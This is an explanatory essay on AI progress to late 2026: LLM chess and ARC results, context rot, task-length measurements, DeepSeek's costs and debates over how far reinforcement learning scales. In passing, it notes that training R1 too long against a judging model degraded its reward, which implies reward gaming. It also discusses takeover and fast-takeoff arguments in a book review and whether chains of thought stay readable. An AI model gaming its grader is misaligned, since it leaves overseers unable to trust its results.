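A program that picks legal moves at random has a rating of 400 on this scale, so o1 was indeed hopeless at chess. However, the full version of o1 made legal moves more often than GPT-4o, the reverse of what Lee saw with o1-preview. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which was not a reasoning model, played far better than either. This fits Lee's guess that a model can play chess fairly well by continuing familiar sequences of moves.

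Illegal chess moves, the basic failure that Lee found, had almost disappeared by late 2026. About one in 14 of o1's moves was illegal, compared with one in 200 of GPT-6 Astra's. The models' chess ratings are less certain, since Gemini 4 Carbon's is based on only 13 games and results vary between tests. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models and gave o3 on its low setting a rating of only 758. Even when models could ask for a list of legal moves, only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

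Finding the best move remained difficult for longer. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives models 100 new positions, written out as text, each with a single best move. In December 2025 the best score by a leading model was below 40 percent. Five chess players, most of them strong, each tried a sample of about 20 positions and scored between 40 and 75 percent.

The improvement is evidence against the strong form of Lee's hypothesis. The models are still LLMs that read and write tokens one after another, so token sequences must be able to represent a chessboard well enough for strong play. Models have also improved at some three-dimensional work. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* reports that some models scored above 90 percent on the company's own benchmark, although they still had clear gaps in their knowledge of the conventions of particular 3D software.

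Models can still fail badly on less familiar problems, even in chess. Pricope (2026), in *RetroChessBench*, asked GPT-6 Astra to work backwards from a position to the moves that must have led to it. Astra has contributed new results on the gaps between prime numbers, but it failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. These figures exaggerate the weakness, because Pricope chose most of the 12 problems partly for Astra's earlier failures on them. In the earlier screening, which is more informative, Astra had two attempts at each of 58 problems and failed at least once on 47.

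In one case the model concluded that a game of 45 single moves was impossible because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop, but the bishop can pass through g6 before the pawn arrives. The model was right about where the pieces could go but treated a temporary obstacle as permanent. Pricope suspects that the training data contains few worked explanations of such problems, though he did not measure this. ARC Prize gave a similar explanation for o1's low score.

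Later ARC results also fit that explanation, without proving it. In December 2024, an unreleased version of o3 scored 76 percent on the original puzzles, and 88 percent with more computing power, but OpenAI had trained it on 75 percent of the dataset. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the public version, which OpenAI had not trained directly on the puzzles, scored 53 percent on the original set and below 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a new and harder one. The third version puts models in unfamiliar environments where they must act over many steps. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. Each new version was also meant to be harder, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation.

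### Longer inputs and longer tasks

Lee's worry about irrelevant text held up through 2025. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Most of them would have done well on the usual test of long inputs, in which a model has to find one fact in a long text. In *Context rot*, Lee (2025) wrote that the problem could hold back further progress.

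Meanwhile, models were completing much longer tasks. METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures software tasks by how long they take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that o1 could do 40-minute tasks and that Claude Opus 4.6, released 14 months later, could do tasks of about 12 hours, 18 times as long. Context windows had not grown to match. Chroma described the largest in 2025 as reaching the millions of tokens, roughly the same as when Lee tested o1. He was therefore probably right that window size was not the main constraint.

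Developers also found ways to reduce the problem. OpenAI reported that two settings improved GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a shorter version. Compaction resembles how Lee said people remember a book, keeping its ideas but forgetting its details. The limit on long inputs has therefore shrunk in practice, but Chroma's tests are too old to show how reliably the models of late 2026 handle long text without such methods.

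### Messy work

In 2024 Lee said that models could not do real work, but by April 2026 his emphasis had shifted to arguing that nobody had a good way to measure whether they could. Like most benchmarks, METR's uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, one task depends on another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. He expected these differences to matter more as models took on tasks lasting weeks or months.

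Even the tidy tasks were becoming hard to use to measure models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest problems in the set. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate to eight hours or to 20. In November, METR again reported rapid progress and growing trouble measuring it, this time for skills used in AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

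OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead looks at what happens when the company's own researchers hand work to coding agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in March the agents completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human intervention, and that by October they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

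This is much closer to the work Lee had in mind than marbles in jars, and the agents' success rate at least doubled in seven months. They still failed at or needed help with more than half of the tasks in both groups. Success also varied widely by kind of task, which a single figure for task length does not show. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

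The estimates also cover only tasks that a researcher has already chosen and handed over. Lee's examples of messy work included the earlier step, when it isn't yet clear what needs doing or whom to ask. OpenAI's completion rates do not measure how well an agent would handle that step.

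## How far reinforcement learning could go: Lee and those who disagree

In September 2024 Lee called o1 the biggest jump in reasoning since GPT-4, but wrote that it was not "truly general". Over the next fifteen months he became confident that AI companies would keep spending heavily and that their models would keep improving. He never shared Amodei's much bolder expectations. In January 2025 Amodei said that 2026 and 2027 would be the critical years, when models would start to surpass people at everything, including designing AI.

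### DeepSeek's costs and Nvidia's shares

A week after DeepSeek released R1, shares of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by nearly 17 percent in a day, erasing almost $600 billion of the company's value. Many people blamed DeepSeek, which seemed to have shown that a leading model needed far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Lee reported in Understanding AI that DeepSeek had trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia GPUs for about two months. That took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Industry insiders estimated that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had taken around 30 million GPU-hours, roughly ten times as much, and Lee was not sure that it was any better.

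DeepSeek saved money through engineering. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for each token. DeepSeek also compressed the data the model stores about earlier tokens and represented some numbers with 8 bits instead of 16. None of this is reinforcement learning, and the $5.6 million does not include the training that turned V3 into R1. The figure is evidence that pretraining had become cheaper, but it does not show what RL would cost on a large scale.

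Lee did not believe DeepSeek had caused the fall in Nvidia's shares. Its models ran on Nvidia chips, and he could not see why Wall Street would take a week to react to R1. He thought it more likely that someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which Trump announced later that day. Lee admitted he couldn't prove this. His main evidence was that the shares did not fall again after the announcement, but that would also be true if investors cared little about the tariffs. One reader offered a simpler explanation, that Nvidia's share price had depended on everyone needing vast quantities of its newest chips, and that DeepSeek had managed with less powerful ones.

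His argument about the longer run is better, and it holds whichever explanation is right. The computing power used to train a leading model had levelled off over the previous year, but Lee thought it "might start to shoot back upwards" as companies put more into reinforcement learning. Even if it didn't, he argued, people would use many more tokens as they got cheaper, just as demand for chips had grown over sixty years of falling computing costs and made chipmakers rich. Reasoning models made this more likely because they give better answers when they write more.

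Lee (2025) reports in *17 predictions for AI in 2026* that the five largest buyers of computing equipment spent $241 billion on capital projects in 2024 and were on course for more than $400 billion in 2025. He gave a 75 percent chance that they would pass $500 billion in 2026. These totals support his view that DeepSeek was not bad news for Nvidia, but they cannot confirm his guess about training because they do not separate the chips that train models from those that run them.

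### The case for scaling up, and its price

Lee's idea that training would need more computing power came from Amodei. In an interview at Davos that January, Amodei said 99.9 percent of the computing power used in training had always gone into pretraining. He said reinforcement learning was bringing large gains because nobody had done it before, and he expected it to keep growing until it used more computing power than pretraining.

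Others soon credited RL with what followed. Patel and AJ (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a SemiAnalysis report from June, that RL was making reasoning models both better and cheaper at real software engineering tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025) that RL had become a major new stage of training. He thought models trained this way developed problem-solving strategies spontaneously. The strongest claim of the three is in a reply beneath *Teaching AI to reason*, an essay by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. According to the reply, which Todd apparently wrote, RL opens up abilities that a model cannot get from predicting internet text.

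Companies acted on this belief. Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including Meta and Google DeepMind, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. This is one supplier's account of its own business, so it is better evidence of what customers were buying than of how well reinforcement learning worked.

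Amodei's 99.9 percent figure helps explain why the early gains were rapid and why they might not last. Suppose a company uses 999 units of computing power for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the amount for reinforcement learning by 1,000 only doubles the company's total, roughly. Multiplying it by another 10 makes that new total about five and a half times as large.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from training them longer with RL and from letting them use more computing power on each answer. A company typically needed 10,000 times as much RL to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute, so the RL multiplier was the square of the inference multiplier. If that relationship held throughout, raising RL spending from the $1 million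 that Amodei mentioned in his essay to $1 billion would bring the same gain as about 32 times as much inference compute.

Ord accepts that the first year's gains were impressive, but he attributes them to the very low starting point and thinks such increases will soon be impractical. He expects most further gains from this method to require models to write far more reasoning tokens. A company pays for training once per model but pays for the extra tokens every time someone asks a question.

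This would worsen a problem that Lee described in November 2025. Before an LLM writes a token, its attention mechanism compares the latest token with every earlier one. A session with ten times as many tokens therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Lee had learned as a student to avoid programs that scale like this, and he was "shocked" to find that one is central to how LLMs work.

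Accuracy also falls as prompts get longer. Lee cited a test by researchers at Adobe, who hid a sentence such as "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" in a long text and asked which character had been to Dresden. In a short prompt, GPT-4o answered 99 percent of such questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88 percent. In a prompt of 32,000 tokens, their scores fell to 70 and 30 percent. Lee thought this was a bad sign for work that takes people days or weeks. He suspected that growth in the length of tasks models could do would run into the limits of attention "relatively soon", and that LLMs might need a fundamental redesign.

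No such limit had appeared by the following April. METR's estimates had risen from nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to a very uncertain 12 hours for its successor. The Adobe result was also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model.

### Why Lee did not expect a fast takeoff

Like Lee, others grew more cautious. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled that in the second half of 2025 people came to expect AI to transform the world later than they had expected before reasoning models arrived.

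But Lee's doubts about a fast takeoff, a sudden, self-reinforcing leap in AI, were more about the world than the models. He explained them in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He did not know when AI would surpass human intelligence, but he expected enough progress over the next decade that people should start taking the question seriously. He thought critics were complacent to dismiss superhuman AI as too distant to worry about.

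Lee doubted that superior intelligence would quickly bring control over the physical world. He argued that living organisms, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to predict fully, however clever. Even a superhuman system would have to run experiments, which are slow. He also expected the first such system to be only slightly ahead of the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months.

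Yudkowsky and Soares often used chess as an analogy, but Lee called it a poor model. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. During training, a program can also learn from millions of games of chess or Go, because each produces a clear result in minutes at almost no cost. Drug trials are too slow and expensive to run in such numbers.

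On 31 December 2025 Lee and his colleague Kai Williams published their forecasts for the coming year, with contributions from eight other people. In a joint introduction, they said they expected models to keep improving but thought the full economic effect would take a while, and they did not think a fast takeoff was close. Lee proposed a test of predictions that growth would explode in 2027. If they were nearly right, there should be signs by late 2026. He was 90 percent confident that real US GDP in the third quarter of 2026 would be no more than 3.5 percent above its level a year earlier. Outside the recovery from Covid, annual growth over the previous decade had never exceeded 3.4 percent.

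This was a safe prediction and a poor test of what reinforcement learning can do, because by Lee's own reasoning, models could improve very quickly while the economy took years to adjust. Williams's forecast is more relevant to reinforcement learning. He gave a 55 percent chance that by the end of 2026 models would complete software tasks that take a person 20 hours. He expected new data centres and AI coding tools to help, but he hesitated because both pretraining and reinforcement learning had "shown diminishing returns".

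### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Diminishing returns are a bigger worry if RL only brings out what pretraining has already put into a model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for something close to this in July 2026 in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He accepts that RL matters, calling it an elephant in the room, but he compares imitation learning to Mount Everest.

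One of his arguments is that RL gives a model much less information per token than imitation learning, which corrects it at every token. In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the result was right or wrong. That is at most one bit of information, and much less if the outcome is predictable. For a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. Byrnes estimated that even if half of all training compute went into RL, RL might supply only 0.01 percent of the information the model learned.

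Readers objected that some bits of information matter far more than others. For example, RL may teach a model when to give up on a failing approach, while pretraining teaches it which pastry a particular Norwegian bakery is known for. Another reader asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their computing power on RL if it is so inefficient. Byrnes largely agreed with the objection and changed a heading to refer to RL's "information content" instead of its contribution to capabilities. He replied that companies pay for RL because it makes a small change that they value highly and cannot get more cheaply, unless their model can imitate another that already has the skill.

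He also pointed out that chains of thought are still mostly readable. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so nothing in RL keeps the reasoning in plain language, and a model that got most of its ability from RL should have drifted away from it. This is suggestive, but readable reasoning can also be a company's choice. After R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read, DeepSeek used rewritten examples to make R1's clearer.

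The most direct evidence comes from a test called pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1 percent but a pass@256 of about 92 percent. A high pass@k at large k shows that the model can produce a right answer, even if it rarely does.

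*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) used this approach to compare models trained by RL with the same models before that training. According to Byrnes's summary, the original model could generally solve the problems that the RL-trained model could, if it had up to a thousand or so attempts. One of his readers added that the RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the originals overtook them when allowed many.

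A made-up case shows how that can happen when training makes a model more reliable but narrows what it can do. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves the first half the time and the second 1 percent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95 percent of the time but never solves the second, because it has abandoned the approach that occasionally worked. Its average score on one attempt rises from 25.5 to 47.5 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original averages about 96 percent and the RL-trained model only 50.

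A model can also score well on pass@k by luck. Answers on the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 63 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A fair comparison has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained models with RL for longer and reported that these models solved some problems that the original models never solved, no matter how many times they tried. Byrnes doubted that this proved RL had taught anything new. If a problem takes 20 steps and the original model has a 10 percent chance of getting each one right, it will solve the whole problem once in 10^20 attempts, or effectively never. If RL raises the chance per step to 95 percent, the model will succeed about 36 percent of the time, even though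 it could sometimes do every one of those steps before RL.

Lee's compounding-error calculation applies here too, so pass@k cannot settle the question for long problems. A model that has learned a new idea could get the same scores as one that has become more reliable at familiar steps. The distinction hardly matters to someone who needs the problem solved, since a model that goes from one success in 10^20 attempts to one in three has gained an ability in any ordinary sense. But it matters for predicting further progress, because better selection cannot help with a step that the model never produces.

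Byrnes admits that his evidence is dated. These experiments used older RL methods and openly available models rather than the strongest ones. One of his readers asked whether anyone had given a leading 2026 model a thousand attempts at current programming or mathematics problems before its RL training. That would be a much better test, but it requires the pre-RL version of the model, which companies seldom release.

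Byrnes also compared LLMs with AlphaZero, the Google program that taught itself chess and Go. Lee had mentioned AlphaZero in January 2025 to explain why R1 excited researchers, since it suggested that models could make a lot of progress without human experts. Byrnes noted that in runs of up to 72 hours, AlphaZero surpassed what players had worked out over centuries. He thought RL had not yet done anything like this for language models. When an LLM produced a result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, mathematicians could understand it using concepts they already had. Someone objected that human discoveries also tend to combine familiar ideas around one small new one. Byrnes replied that this was true only of a small enough step, and that such steps had taken number theory from nothing to some of the deepest mathematics there is.

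AI mathematics has advanced a lot since he wrote that in July 2026, so his judgement of how new the results are may already be out of date. His argument about where the ability comes from is harder to test against newer results, because a model that proves a theorem has usually gone through both pretraining and RL, and we can't tell from the proof alone how much each contributed.

### Work that no program can grade

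In 2024, Lee doubted whether RL could work for language tasks, where software cannot easily check the answer. Since then, companies have greatly extended the range of tasks that software can check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of firms building practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

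Patel thought this strategy fitted badly with the belief that human-like AI was close. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, as people do, there is little point in training them to use Excel beforehand, and that if they won't, companies must keep training them in one skill after another. The first half of this argument is too strong, because a company may profit from a model that can use Excel this year even if next year's could teach itself, and a model that already has many skills may learn new ones more easily. But Patel was right that training a model in many separate skills is different from giving it the general ability that Lee found missing in o1.

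For writing or advice, where there is no single correct answer, a company can use another model to grade each response, perhaps with a rubric that lists what a good one should contain. The reward is then automatic but still not objective, as DeepSeek found when it trained R1 for too long against the model that judged helpfulness.

People can also correct the model as it works. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought AI companies were already doing this on a large scale. An expert gives the model hints until it solves a problem, then the company deletes the hints and trains the model on what remains. If the commenter is right, the industry has partly returned to the expert corrections Stéphane Ross used for the racing game. This method works where answers are hard to check automatically, but it needs a lot of skilled labour, which RL on checkable problems was supposed to save.

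Byrnes expects LLMs to do best where they have both human examples to imitate and results that software can check. Debugging has both, since programmers have written a vast amount about it and a program can test whether a fix works. He thinks it is an open question whether checkable rewards alone would be enough in a field far from anything people have thought about. Lee has doubts about the opposite case, where human examples are plentiful but nobody can write a program to check the results.

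Another commenter on the same post doubted that training on curated or corrected examples would be enough outside a few fields, such as programming and easily checked mathematics. In other fields, results take a long time to arrive and conditions keep changing, so this commenter expected companies to turn to live RL, in which the model keeps learning from its own fresh attempts. Slow results would hamper live RL too, because a company can run thousands of copies of a programming exercise at once but may have to wait three years to learn whether a business plan has succeeded. Lee had made a similar point about superhuman AI in his review, arguing that progress often depends less on brainpower than on the time it takes to gain real-world experience.
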